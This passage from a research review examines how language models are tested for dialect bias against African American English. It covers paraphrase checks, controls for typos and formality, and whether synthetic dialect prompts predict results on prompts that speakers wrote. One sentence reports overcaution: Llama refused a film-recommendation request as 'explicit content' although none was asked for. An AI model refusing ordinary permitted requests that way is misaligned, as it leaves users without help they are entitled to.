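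More advanced scores, such as BERTScore, use a language model to compare the meanings of words. *RoMe* (2022) altered text in five ways and compared several scores with people's judgments of how similar in meaning two texts were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlation was 0.01 to 0.06 for BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and 0.07 to 0.24 for BERTScore. The altered text wasn't in dialect, and newer scores may do better.

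*A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) builds on a proposal by Sun and colleagues for a simple test of whether a score is fair to a dialect. A score fails if it rates a sentence with a changed meaning as at least as similar to the original as a correct dialect version. A tester could try this with 100 AAE rewrites that have passed the blind check and 100 copies of the SAE originals with one fact changed in each.

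Dialect can have a large effect on such comparisons. Yang compared texts by how training on each one would adjust a language model. SAE and AAE versions of the same content had an average similarity of 0.35, while unrelated SAE texts averaged 0.57. Someone who used this measure to check paraphrases, which isn't its purpose, would conclude that unrelated SAE texts were closer in meaning than a prompt and its AAE version.

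*Back-translation* into SAE, which Zhou and colleagues used to check their exam questions, can hide a mistake because the model tends to produce the most likely SAE sentence. If a writer mistakenly changes "Sue is at the grocery store" to "Sue be at the grocery store", and the model translates this back as "Sue is at the grocery store", the two SAE sentences match even though the AAE sentence means something else. Back-translation can also make a correct AAE sentence seem doubtful, as GPT-4's mistranslation of "It used to be broken controllers", described earlier, would have done.

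*Grammaticality judgments* don't show whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. Ziems and colleagues say that Multi-VALUE's rules "preserve semantics", but their judges were looking for ungrammatical changes and didn't have to answer any questions. "Sue be at the grocery store" would pass because it is grammatical, even if the rewrite changed the meaning.

The same weakness has affected tests in SAE. MathCheck, a set of math problems, includes paraphrases written by GPT-4 Turbo, and its makers checked whether the wording was plausible. For *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) read 40 of MathCheck's 129 groups of problems by hand and found a faulty paraphrase in four of them. In one, a man's weight was 2 less than 4 times 125, or 498, but the paraphrase added an extra doubling before the subtraction, which gave 998.

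Finally, a tester can *ask a language model* whether the rewrite is a valid paraphrase. In ReDial, a person looked again only if GPT-4o rejected the rewrite three times out of three. If GPT-4o detected a particular fault 70% of the time and its answers were independent, it would reject the rewrite all three times only 34% of the time (0.7³). Sending the rewrite to a person after any single rejection would catch the fault 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). The real difference would be smaller, because a model that misses a fault once is likely to miss it again. Still, acting on a single rejection requires only some extra reading.

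Models can also approve rewrites too readily. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), people reviewed 60 rewrites of short texts and found that four (about 7%) differed slightly in meaning from the originals. GPT-4.1 accepted 569 of 570 rewrites. It may have been right to ignore small differences, but its approval adds little to the human review. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models being tested, and the paper acknowledges that this check wasn't independent.

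Telling a model to preserve meaning doesn't reliably prevent errors either. Thomas and Thomas told GPT-4o to preserve the "exact logical content" of mathematical statements, but 7 of the 15 paraphrases they audited in one category, which changed connecting words such as "if", were wrong. For example, any number that divides two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o changed this to say that a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1.

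A model is more useful if it gets only the rewrite and has to fill in the list of facts, quoting the words that support each entry. De Timmerman and colleagues required such quotations when they used models to find AAE features. A person can check a quotation in seconds. But a wrong entry may only mean that the model misread the AAE, so an AAE speaker still has to decide whether the rewrite is at fault.

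### Harder wording is not a changed request

A rewrite can be harder for a model than the original and still be a fair test. Another ReDial problem describes a series with 8 books and 10 movies. In the AAE version, the question is how many more movies than books "is there gon be" in the series if you read 19 books and watched 61 movies. The extra numbers distracted GPT-4o, although it ignored irrelevant information in the SAE prompts. The future *gon* and the "if" may have made the numbers look relevant. But reading a book doesn't change how many books are in a series, so the answer is still 2. The pair is therefore valid, and GPT-4o's failure should count toward the dialect gap.

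A pair stays if a careful AAE speaker with enough time would reach the original answer from the rewritten prompt. If the rewrite has changed the request, the pair has to be repaired or removed. This decision doesn't depend on model results, even if every model passes or every model fails.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changed names and number formats in math problems, such as "$5" to "5 dollars", and discarded any pair in which the change made the problem ambiguous. That is a good policy for dialect prompts too, provided that speakers of African American English decide what is ambiguous. To them, "He ain't never been late" means that he has never been late, so it should be kept even though it might puzzle someone who expects two negatives to cancel.

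An automatic check that works well in SAE can mislead in a dialect test. Thomas and Thomas flagged a MathCheck paraphrase if all four of their models solved the original problem and at least three failed the paraphrase. The check cost less than $10 and flagged 4 of the 129 groups. When several good models fail only the paraphrase, a faulty paraphrase is a plausible explanation. In a dialect test, however, a serious weakness shared by all the models would produce the same pattern, so dropping the flagged pairs would remove the strongest evidence of a dialect gap.

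Even in MathCheck, one flagged paraphrase may have been correct but harder. It changed "half an hour a day" to "30 minutes a day", and all four models multiplied by 30 without converting to hours. If the rest of the problem stayed the same, the correct answer did too. The check also missed all four faults that Thomas and Thomas found by hand, because the models gave the intended answers anyway.

A tester can therefore use model failures to decide which pairs to read first, but not which to drop. A tester who does this should also read a random sample of the pairs that the models passed.

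### What wrong pairs cost

Suppose that 3% of the rewrites have a different correct answer from the originals, the answer key stays the same, and a model scores 85%. If the altered prompts are as easy as the rest and the model follows their wording faithfully, it will solve 85% of them and get no credit:

0.03 × 0.85 = 0.0255, or about 2.6 percentage points

In a set the size of ReDial, 3% is about 36 pairs, and the model would lose credit for about 31 correct answers. That is about as large as the whole gap that Lin and colleagues report for o1, a net loss of 32 pairs.

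The 2.6 points are an upper bound under these assumptions, not an estimate of ReDial's error rate, which Lin and colleagues don't report. We can't estimate that rate from the two doubtful problems discussed above, because they weren't chosen at random. The errors would have a smaller effect if the model sometimes gave the original answer despite the changed wording. If it did so half the time, they would add only about 1.3 points to the gap. Changed answers are also a much less plausible explanation for larger gaps. They could account for GPT-4o's gap of 11.6 points only if they affected about 14% of the rewrites.

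Wrong pairs can also change the ranking of models, because some models follow the altered wording and others give the answer in the key. When Thomas and Thomas removed the four flagged groups from MathCheck, GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth. The counts below, calculated from their percentages, show how many problems each model solved in both wordings.

| Model | Before, out of 129 | After, out of 125 |
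|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 123 |
| GPT-4o | 122 | 119 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 121 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 120 |

Thomas and Thomas present this as evidence that faulty paraphrases had inflated GPT-4o's score. That may be true, but their method makes such a change likely. It removes problems that most of the models failed, which helps those models and hurts any that solved them. The three models below Sonnet were also only one problem apart to begin with. The ranking would be fairer if people judged the paraphrases without knowing which models had failed them.

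A small sample can't rule out an error rate that matters. If a check of *n* random pairs finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). The reviewers in *Auditing Failure Attribution* found no serious change of meaning in 60 rewrites, which is compatible with a rate of up to 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 pairs with no errors. A tester who wants to report a gap of 2 or 3 points should check at least 300 pairs, and preferably all of them.

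Readers also miss some errors, and planting known errors shows how many. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tests automatic fact-checking methods this way, using a language model to replace selected facts in an answer with plausible but wrong ones while keeping the text fluent. A tester could change one fact in each of 50 good AAE rewrites and mix the altered rewrites in with the others. Some of the changes should be subtle, such as *been* for *done*, because a wrong number is easier to spot than an added "considered".

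If the readers catch 40 of the 50 planted errors, they find about 80% of errors. If they also find 24 real errors in 1,000 rewrites, the set probably contained about 30, and six remain after the repairs. Those six could still add about half a point to the gap for a model that scores 85%.

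## Separating dialect from typos, formality and profanity

Two versions of a prompt can ask for the same thing and still differ in more than dialect. In the sample math prompt that Lin and colleagues print from ReDial, the SAE instructions have 20 words before the answer markers, and the AAE instructions have 32. The AAE version also opens with the filler "Bet" and misspells "then" as "tehn". If a model does worse on this version, the cause could be the AAE grammar, the length, the filler, the typo or the casual tone.

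A blind reader wouldn't flag typos, profanity or a change in formality in a dialect rewrite, because the request still has the same answer. But these changes make it harder to tell why a model failed. A model that misreads "tehn" fails everyone who types carelessly, and training it on more African American English (AAE) may not help.

### When the SAE side is the translation

Harvey and colleagues found a serious case of this problem in the AAVE/SAE Paired Dataset. Its original tweets come from a set of 830,000 that researchers had classified as AAE by vocabulary and location. The dataset's creators took those with at least a 99.9% estimated probability of being AAE and had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers translate them into SAE.

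Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used these pairs to test five language models, including GPT-4, for prejudice. They asked the models to link the writer of each tweet with adjectives, jobs and criminal sentences. The models linked the AAE versions with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality. This is evidence of dialect prejudice only if dialect is the sole difference between the two versions.

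The workers' instructions made that unlikely. They described SAE as the English of formal settings such as professional communication, and told workers to spell out acronyms like "lol", correct the punctuation and delete emoticons. These edits make a tweet more formal without changing its dialect, since speakers of every dialect write "lol".

The workers were supposed to replace the n-word but keep other swear words, yet they often removed those too. Harvey and colleagues searched the pairs for ten common swear words and found that in over 10% of pairs, the AAE tweet contained more of them than its SAE version. The true share may be higher, because the list has no abbreviations such as "Mfers", which one worker changed to "the people".

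Another of their examples has no obvious AAE grammar. The tweet is about people who say "that's funny" to be polite. The worker changed "ppl" to "people", "that's" to "that is" and "you failed" to "you were not funny at all", which lengthened the text from 25 words to 34. If a model treats the two versions differently, AAE grammar can't be the reason.

Swearing is a particular problem because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, toxic prompts tend to get more toxic responses from language models. But Harvey and colleagues didn't repeat Hofmann and colleagues' test on cleaned-up pairs, so we don't know how much of that test's result comes from style. Swearing would need a very strong effect to explain the result alone. If a tenth of the pairs differ in swearing, it would have to shift ratings by 2 points in each of those pairs to produce an average difference of 0.2 points. Formality is the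 bigger worry because the instructions changed it throughout the dataset.

Translators leave their habits in whichever version they write. ReDial's writers turned SAE into AAE, so additions such as "Bet" are on the AAE side, where a tester would look for them. Translating from dialect to standard puts such changes in the control version, which testers are less likely to check. The pairs in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* carry the same risk because a language model wrote the SAE side. Deas and colleagues' rule against unnecessary changes reduced the risk in their dataset.

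Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the AAE tweets with other people's tweets that the classifier didn't link to AAE. These should be about as informal, and they haven't been translated. However, they're about other things, so the two sets differ in subject instead of formality. That may be acceptable in a study of how models judge writers, if there are enough tweets. It doesn't work for measuring a dialect gap, which requires two versions of the same request.

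### Changing one feature in a pupil's answer

Text can be translated from AAE without tidying up everything else. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025) searched answers that pupils at schools with many African American pupils had typed into ASSISTments, an American learning platform. They looked for double negatives, verbs without standard agreement ("you is"), *done* for *did*, and habitual *be*. One member of the team then read the matches and removed the false ones, leaving 394 answers. Only 52 of the 143 apparent cases of habitual *be* were real.

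The same person wrote a control version of each answer and changed only the feature being tested. For example, "Its N because you is talking bout answers" became "Its N because you are talking bout answers". Both versions omit the apostrophe in "Its" and use "bout", so they have the same typos, length and tone.

GPT-4o graded both versions from 0 to 4. The originals scored 0.02 points lower on average (95% confidence interval: 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher). This result doesn't establish that GPT-4o grades AAE fairly. Some controls still contained other AAE features, so the comparison measures the effect of one feature in an answer that may have several. Siedahmed and colleagues say that removing all of them might have produced a significant difference. The average score was also only about 1.4 out of 4, so many answers had little room to score lower.

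Even an edit that changes only one feature can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so it needs to be checked. One pupil wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars", which in AAE means that nobody can pay more than 12 dollars. The control version is "any one can pay more than 12$ dollars", which means the opposite.

The team also tried a grading prompt that described the four features and told GPT-4o not to penalise them. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the controls. But this prompt also had a looser standard for the top grade. It asked only for complete and correct work, while the prompt without the note on dialect required a "complete explanation or justification". A more lenient rubric would raise both sets of scores, so much of the increase may have nothing to do with dialect.

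### Typos that are as hard to predict as AAE

Lin and colleagues asked whether AAE lowers scores simply because it is unfamiliar text. They measured unfamiliarity by *perplexity*, which is higher when a model finds each next piece of text (a token) harder to predict. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the ones before it, the formula is

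perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. AAE was harder to predict for all three models that Lin and colleagues measured.

| Model | Perplexity, SAE prompts | Perplexity, AAE prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.4 | 17.5 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 5.9 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 7.1 | 15.9 |

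They then gradually added noise to the SAE prompts, replacing, deleting and inserting characters and words until the prompts were harder to predict than the AAE ones. The noise lowered scores, but the two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3-Medium, still did worse on AAE prompts than on SAE prompts with similar perplexity.

Unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, can't explain the whole loss on AAE for these two models. The comparison with noisy text may even understate the unexplained part, because deleting words at random can remove a number that the problem needs, whereas ReDial's writers had to keep every number.

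The experiment doesn't show that AAE grammar caused the rest of the loss. Adding noise doesn't make a prompt casual or reword its instructions, which, as discussed earlier, may affect whether a model reasons before answering. Equal average perplexity can also hide differences between prompts, because a typo in a character's name may raise perplexity as much as an unusual verb form that the answer depends on.

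A closer comparison would add a third version of each prompt, in which SAE speakers reword it as casually as the AAE writers did. The dialect gap then splits into two parts:

SAE score − AAE score = (SAE score − casual SAE score) + (casual SAE score − AAE score)

Suppose a model scores 83% on the original SAE prompts, 77% on the casual ones and 72% on the AAE ones. Casual rewording accounts for 6 points of the 11-point gap between SAE and AAE, which leaves 5 for the dialect. Comparing the casual prompts with the AAE ones also deals with the translation problem, because a person has reworded both.

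### Rufus, with and without typos

In the Rufus audit, Harvey and colleagues varied dialect and typing separately. Their 30 questions, each in SAE and the five Multi-VALUE dialects, made 180 prompts. Each prompt appeared in four forms: unchanged, in lower case, in lower case without punctuation, and in lower case with typos and no punctuation. A script made the typos by doubling, dropping or swapping letters, or replacing a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard.

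The researchers typed all 720 prompts by hand into Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's app. They marked poor responses as *unsure* if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed not to have the information, and as *incorrect* if the response contained a factual error or failed to point to the relevant text on the product page. In one case, a typo had turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", and Rufus replied that these are known for their "vintage aesthetic".

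| Dialect, compared with SAE | More unsure responses? | More incorrect responses? |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | Not significantly | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Indian English | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Singaporean English | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Appalachian English | Not significantly | Not significantly |
| Chicano English | Not significantly | Not significantly |

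The result for Chicano English is hard to interpret, because Multi-VALUE had left many of those prompts unchanged.

Because every dialect appears with and without typos, the typos can't explain the differences in the table. The design can also show whether typos cause more errors in a dialect than in SAE. If typos raise the error rate from 10% to 20% in SAE and from 25% to 45% in AAE, they widen the gap between the two from 15 points to 25.

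Harvey and colleagues conclude that typos worsen the disparity, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among the prompts with typos, they report significantly more errors than in Standard American English only for Singaporean English (p < 0.05). Each combination of dialect and form has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes its error rate by more than 3 percentage points. Their analysis of variance found differences among the combinations, but if it compared all 24, it would find differences even if typos hurt every dialect equally.

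The clearest pattern was in prompts that left out a form of *to be*, as in the jacket question described earlier. On questions about a specific product, Rufus was wrong for 6 of 108 prompts with the verb and 25 of 36 without it. It searched for other products instead of answering. The difference is too large to be chance, although the 36 prompts probably come from only nine rewrites in four forms each.

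The cause may have little to do with AAE, because without its verb the question looks like something a person would type into a search box. A tester could check this by asking "jacket machine washable" in SAE. If Rufus runs a search for that too, it is probably treating short questions as searches. AAE speakers would still get worse service, but Amazon would know what to fix.

### Grammar, typos and dialect rewrites in one study

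*PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026), a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, compared several kinds of rewriting on three small models. For the part on film recommendations, Lacalamita wrote 200 requests for ten films and produced 127 grammatical variants of each, one for every combination of seven changes, such as dropping *to be* or using a double negative. Each request also had six variants with typos, each with a different kind.

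The requests had no correct answer, so Lacalamita looked at how the recommended films changed. One measure was each film's number of ratings on IMDb, a film database. The table shows the change in the typical number of ratings, calculated from the thesis's estimates. "None clear" means the change wasn't statistically significant.

| Change to the request | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | DeepSeek 7B |
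|---|---|---|---|
| Missing *to be* | None clear | +18% | None clear |
| Double negative | +5% | +19% | None clear |
| Doubled letters | None clear | +18% | None clear |
| Neighbouring keys | +9% | +49% | None clear |
| Spaces added or removed | +16% | +394% | +88% |
| Scrambled letters | +18% | +175% | +55% |

So a user with many typos gets more blockbusters. Scrambling changes far more of the text than the grammatical edits do, so this result doesn't show that typos matter more than grammar. Scrambling alters the inside of every word with at least four letters, while dropping *to be* removes a word or two. Doubling letters, a milder typo, affected Llama about as much as the grammatical changes did. A fair comparison needs comparable amounts of change, for instance by matching perplexity, as Lin and colleagues did, or by using each change as often as real users do.

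The grammatical variants are also a poor model of any dialect. When Lacalamita applied all seven changes at once, "the stuff I put on with friends in the evening" became "stuff I put on friends evening", which no longer means the same thing.

Two of Lacalamita's precautions are worth copying. One is to send the unchanged request ten times. Even at the setting that should make models least random, they didn't always recommend the same films, and for GPT-4o-mini this variation was about as large as the effect of the double negative. The other is to count unusable answers separately, because leaving them out without reporting them would hide some of the worst failures. Llama returned a usable list for all 200 original requests but failed on 5.9% of those with typos, sometimes because it refused to provide "explicit content" although the request hadn't asked for any.

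Lacalamita tested whole-dialect rewrites in a separate task from the film requests. The models rated how acceptable it was to share certain information in an educational setting, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote the scenarios in AAE, Indian English and "Gen Z English", among others. Lacalamita reports that typos and dialect rewrites both shifted the ratings significantly towards "more restrictive values", while grammatical changes had minimal effects. If typos and AAE shift a model's ratings in the same direction, the direction alone can't show that the model is reacting to the dialect. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the models under test, which creates the risk of circularity described earlier.

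*PARSE* can also add typos to the dialect rewrites. It gives every version of a scenario the same kind of typo, so the AAE version doesn't get scrambled letters while the SAE version gets a doubled one. The Gen Z rewrites could serve as a control for informality, since a model that reacts equally to them and to the AAE rewrites may be responding to slang in general. The control is imperfect because Gen Z slang and AAE share some vocabulary.

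### Artificial typos and people's own

Neither Harvey and colleagues nor Lacalamita compared their artificial typos with real users' typos. Lacalamita describes five of the six kinds as common typing errors and says that scrambled letters aren't natural. But even realistic kinds of error can occur at an unrealistic rate. By default, *PARSE* changes about 60% of the letters in each word it selects, or about four of the seven in "friends", whereas people who mistype that word usually get most of its letters right.

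People also make mistakes that these programs don't. The pupils' answers that Siedahmed and colleagues print include "Its" for "It's", "zero's" for "zeros", "12$ dollars" and a phrase typed twice. Apart from the apostrophes, a spelling checker would flag few of these. Phones add errors when they autocorrect a word to the wrong one, which leaves a correctly spelled sentence with a different meaning.

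In AAE, typos can be hard to tell from dialect spellings. One pupil wrote "hudred" for "hundred", which could be a slip, but Siedahmed and colleagues think it may reflect a pronunciation without the *n*. Correcting all the typos in a set of AAE messages may therefore remove some of the dialect. Models may not distinguish typos from dialect spellings either. Lacalamita explains that a misspelled word often splits into several unfamiliar tokens, and a spelling such as "raisin'" could split the same way.

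Indirect evidence suggests that the kind of typo matters. Lacalamita cites research by Tasawong and colleagues, who trained search systems to handle artificial letter swaps and omissions. The training improved results on those errors, but they note that such methods have difficulty with kinds of errors that weren't in the training data. A model's score on one kind of typo may therefore not predict its score on another well.

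A direct test of artificial typos would start with requests that people typed themselves. Someone who knows the dialect would correct only the typos, and a program would then add the same number of artificial ones to the corrected text. If a model lost 2 points on the people's typos and 5 on the program's, compared with the corrected text, the artificial typos would be exaggerating the problem. Running the test separately on AAE and SAE requests would show whether the exaggeration is equal in both. Until someone does this, results with artificial typos are better for comparing dialects under the same conditions than for estimating how many real requests fail.

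### Choosing controls

If speakers of African American English (AAE) write to a chatbot casually, a test that controls for style by making every prompt formal will miss some of the problems they have. A tester who wants to know how well the chatbot serves these users should keep the style they use, including typos. Controls are for finding out whether the dialect itself causes these problems. Swearing isn't a feature of AAE, so adding it to make prompts sound authentic would build a stereotype into the test.

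Length is hard to control by rewriting, because padding an SAE prompt adds fillers. It is simpler to recalculate the dialect gap using only the pairs whose versions are within, say, 10% of each other in length. Those pairs may also contain less dialect, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that length was the cause.

| Control | How to do it | What it helps to separate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
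| Style-matched SAE | SAE speakers reword the prompt as casually as the AAE writers did | Dialect from informality, fillers and the effects of rewriting | Needs more writers, and casual SAE may share features with AAE |
| Typos crossed with dialect | Test each dialect with and without the same kind and number of typos | Dialect from typing errors | Artificial typos may not behave like people's own |
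| Length matching | Recalculate the gap on pairs of similar length | Dialect from longer or shorter prompts | Fewer pairs, perhaps with less dialect in them |
| One feature at a time | Change a single AAE feature and leave everything else alone | One feature from the rest of the dialect and style | Misses the effect of several features together |
| Equal swearing | Count swear words on both sides and set aside pairs that differ | Dialect from profanity | Word lists miss abbreviations and unusual spellings |
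| Repeated SAE prompts | Send the same prompt several times | Dialect from random variation in the answers | Costs more and shows nothing about style |

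## Testing whether synthetic gaps predict gaps on speaker-written prompts

Good controls help explain where a synthetic gap comes from, but that gap may still differ from the gap on speakers' own wording. To test whether one predicts the other, a tester needs speakers' versions of the same prompts, and can then run several models on both sets and compare the two dialect gaps for each model. Few researchers have done this for English dialects. Compared with the gap on speakers' wording, the synthetic gap was somewhat too large in the test that came with Multi-VALUE and generally much too small in the one that came with ReDial.

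### Four measures of agreement

The gaps below are invented, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap on speakers' prompts | Gap on synthetic prompts | Synthetic gap ÷ speakers' gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 0.33 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 0.63 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

The easiest test to pass is whether the two gaps have the *same sign*. Every model here does worse in dialect on both sets, which is evidence of a weakness. But most models lose some accuracy on any unusual text, so the signs can agree even if the synthetic prompts are poor dialect. The tester should also count only gaps larger than chance would produce.

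A buyer choosing between models needs the *same ranking*. Kendall's tau measures this by taking every pair of models and checking whether both sets put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The four models form six pairs, and only A and B change places, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Two models are too few for this test because their order would match by luck half the time. With five models, the chance of a perfect match by luck is 1 in 120.

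Claims about the size of the gap depend on the ratio in the last column being consistent. If synthetic gaps were always half the size of speakers' gaps, a tester could double them. Here the ratio runs from 0.33 to 0.63, so a 3-point synthetic gap in a new model could correspond to a real gap of about 5 to 9 points. The ratio is also useless when the speakers' gap is close to zero, because tiny changes in either gap then change the ratio a lot.

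Finally, a developer looking for the cause of the failures wants both sets to produce *failures on the same items*. Suppose a model gets 800 SAE prompts right but fails 120 of them in the speakers' wording and 80 in the synthetic wording. If the failures were unrelated, about 12 prompts (120 × 80 / 800) would fail in both. If 60 do, the synthetic set reproduces half of the failures on the speakers' wording, and 20 of its 80 failures are false alarms. Two gaps can be equal without this overlap, for example if double negatives cause one and reworded instructions cause the other.

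Speech researchers have used similar measures to test synthetic recordings. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) used speech generators to produce spoken versions of the sentences in real Turkish recordings, then compared how well speech recognition systems transcribed the real and synthetic versions. They set a pass mark for every measure before computing any results, including a tau of at least 0.80 for the ranking of the systems. Setting pass marks in advance is a good precaution for dialect tests too, because almost any synthetic set will do well on some measure.

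Their results show that synthetic speech can do well on one measure and poorly on another. On Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, synthetic speech from a generator called Chatterbox ranked six recognition systems in exactly the same order as the real recordings did. On a second collection, VoxForge, tau was only 0.73 to 0.87. Even on Common Voice, the difficulty of individual sentences in synthetic speech had a correlation of only 0.35 to 0.55 with their difficulty in real speech, depending on the voice and the recording conditions. Another generator, VoxCPM2, reached 0.62 on sentence difficulty when it imitated the original speakers, but the error rate on its speech was 10.2 points lower than on the real recordings. For estimating the real error rate, 507 of these synthetic recordings were about as useful as three real ones.

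### Comparing gaps instead of scores

A synthetic dataset can easily pass a validity test that compares the wrong numbers. In *PolySpeech-100*, Yang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword texts in Chinese dialects and a speech generator to read them aloud. They call the result "a valid proxy" for human speech because models' performance on it correlated at 0.83 with their performance on human recordings.

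ReDial shows why such a correlation isn't enough. Across the 13 models that Lin and colleagues tested, the correlation between the SAE score and the AAE score is 0.99. By this standard, the SAE prompts would be an excellent substitute for AAE prompts, although they contain no AAE. Some models are generally better than others, which produces most of the correlation. The tester should correlate the gaps instead, because subtracting each model's SAE score removes much of the effect of general ability.

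Gaps are harder to predict, partly because they are less stable. Lin and colleagues ran 12 of the models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The prompts came from the same speakers each time, but the tau between the two rankings of the models by gap is only 0.21. GPT-4o had the largest gap of the 12 without the instruction and the second smallest with it.

Some of this is a real change in how the models work, not noise. But a synthetic set is unlikely to reproduce a ranking that the speakers' own prompts don't reproduce. Before judging a synthetic set, a tester should split the speakers' prompts into random halves and measure how well the gaps on one half predict the gaps on the other. That result is a realistic upper limit on how well the synthetic set can predict the speakers' gaps.

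### Multi-VALUE's test on conversational questions

Ziems and colleagues compared synthetic and speaker-corrected versions of CoQA, in which a model reads a passage and answers a series of questions. They changed only the questions and left the passages in SAE, since a dialect speaker might ask about a standard text. They tested BERT, a 2018 Google language model, and RoBERTa, after training each on the SAE version of the task. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer.

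| Model and dialect | SAE | Synthetic | Corrected by speakers | Synthetic gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Indian English | 77.2 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| RoBERTa, Indian English | 81.8 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| BERT, Chicano English | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| RoBERTa, Chicano English | 81.8 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The synthetic and corrected gaps have the same sign in all four rows. For Indian English, the synthetic questions overstated the corrected gap by 31% for BERT and 39% for RoBERTa. The Chicano English gaps are too small for their ratios to mean much. BERT has the larger gap throughout, but two models provide only weak evidence about ranking. The published scores are averages, so they don't show whether the models failed on the same questions.

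Ziems and colleagues expected the overstatement because synthetic text may contain more dialect features than people naturally use. They describe the synthetic results as a "lower bound on performance", meaning that a model should do at least as well on the real dialect. If this held generally, a tester could treat a synthetic gap as a worst case and stop worrying about models that pass.

The corrected questions are a poor test of that idea, though, because they started as Multi-VALUE's output. Speakers saw only questions that the program had changed, and they could accept the program's version, rephrase it or remove a faulty change. They couldn't reword questions that the program had left alone, even if they would have asked them differently.

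This matters most for Chicano English, where the program left 78% of the 7,983 questions unchanged and speakers accepted 82.7% of the rest. If the accepted questions were not edited, about 96% of the Chicano English questions are identical in the two sets, so the two gaps could hardly have differed much. For Indian English, the identical share is about 71%, which leaves more room for the gaps to differ, but most of the reference questions still match the program's output.

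The synthetic set may overstate the gap because it contains more changed questions, rather than because its dialect is dense. The synthetic Indian English set contains 6,825 changed questions, while the corrected set contains 5,289. The other 1,536 presumably went back to their SAE wording when speakers removed the faulty changes. If each changed question lowered a model's score by the same number of points on average, the difference in counts alone would make the synthetic gap 1.29 times the corrected one (6,825 / 5,289), close to BERT's ratio of 1.31. The remaining Indian English questions may therefore have been about as hard in both sets. Comparing only the questions that differ from SAE in both versions would show whether they were.

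### When the synthetic prompts and the reference share a source

If one program influences both the test and the standard for judging it, the two will agree partly because of that shared influence. In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) measured how large this effect can be in Korean regional dialects.

Han trained the same language model on real dialect sentences in one run and on rule-made ones in another. The question was how much of the benefit of real data the synthetic data could provide:

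recovery = (score after synthetic training − score before training) / (score after real training − score before training)

One measure of the models' dialect writing counted words from a list of regional forms, and on it the best synthetic training recovered 92% of the benefit. On a related measure, whether the words matched the requested region, it recovered 119%, which would suggest that imitation dialect is better training material than real dialect. Han then found that the rules could produce every form on the scoring list. When the model's sentences were instead compared with sentences people had said, recovery was 72%.

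To test the explanation, Han removed a fifth of the regional forms from the rules, retrained the model on the same number of examples and scored it only on the removed forms. Recovery on the first measure was 8.1%, compared with 91.8% on the same forms for a model trained with the full rules. The three measures that didn't depend on the list, including comprehension and identifying the region, rose by 2 to 3 points. The model had therefore lost the forms removed from the rules without becoming worse at dialect in general.

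Han's results come from training a model, so they don't estimate how far shared construction distorts a dialect gap. Most conditions also had a single training run, and no people judged the sentences. But the effect is large, and the measure of overlap is easy to adapt. A tester can list the ways in which the speakers' prompts differ from SAE and calculate

coverage = differences that the generator can produce / all differences

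Coverage should be close to 1 for the corrected Chicano English questions, because the generator proposed almost all of the differences. It would be lower for ReDial, since no grammatical rule turns "encode the final answer" into "wrap that answer up". Agreement between the synthetic gap and the gap on a reference set is much better evidence when the reference set has low coverage.

The same problem arises when a developer uses synthetic prompts both to repair a model and to check the repair. Ziems and colleagues trained BERT on synthetic Indian English, which raised its score by 4.3 points on the synthetic questions and 2.8 on the corrected ones. For RoBERTa, the gains were 4.2 and 2.8. As they note, whatever helped on the synthetic test also helped on the corrected one. But the synthetic test overstated the benefit by about half, mostly because its gap was larger before training.

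An example from speech recognition shows how this could lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) trained a speech recogniser on either recordings of children or computer-generated imitations of their voices. The table shows the percentage of words the recogniser got wrong.

| Training | Errors on synthetic children's speech | Errors on real children's speech |
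|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.7% | 19.8% |
| Synthetic speech | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Real speech | 4.4% | 8.8% |

Training a recogniser on synthetic speech removed 73% of the errors on synthetic speech but only 17% of those on real speech. Someone with only the synthetic test would choose this recogniser, even though it makes nearly twice as many errors on real children's speech as the other recogniser. Similarly, a model trained on rule-made AAE could do well on rule-made prompts without understanding AAE speakers much better.

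### ReDial's density experiment

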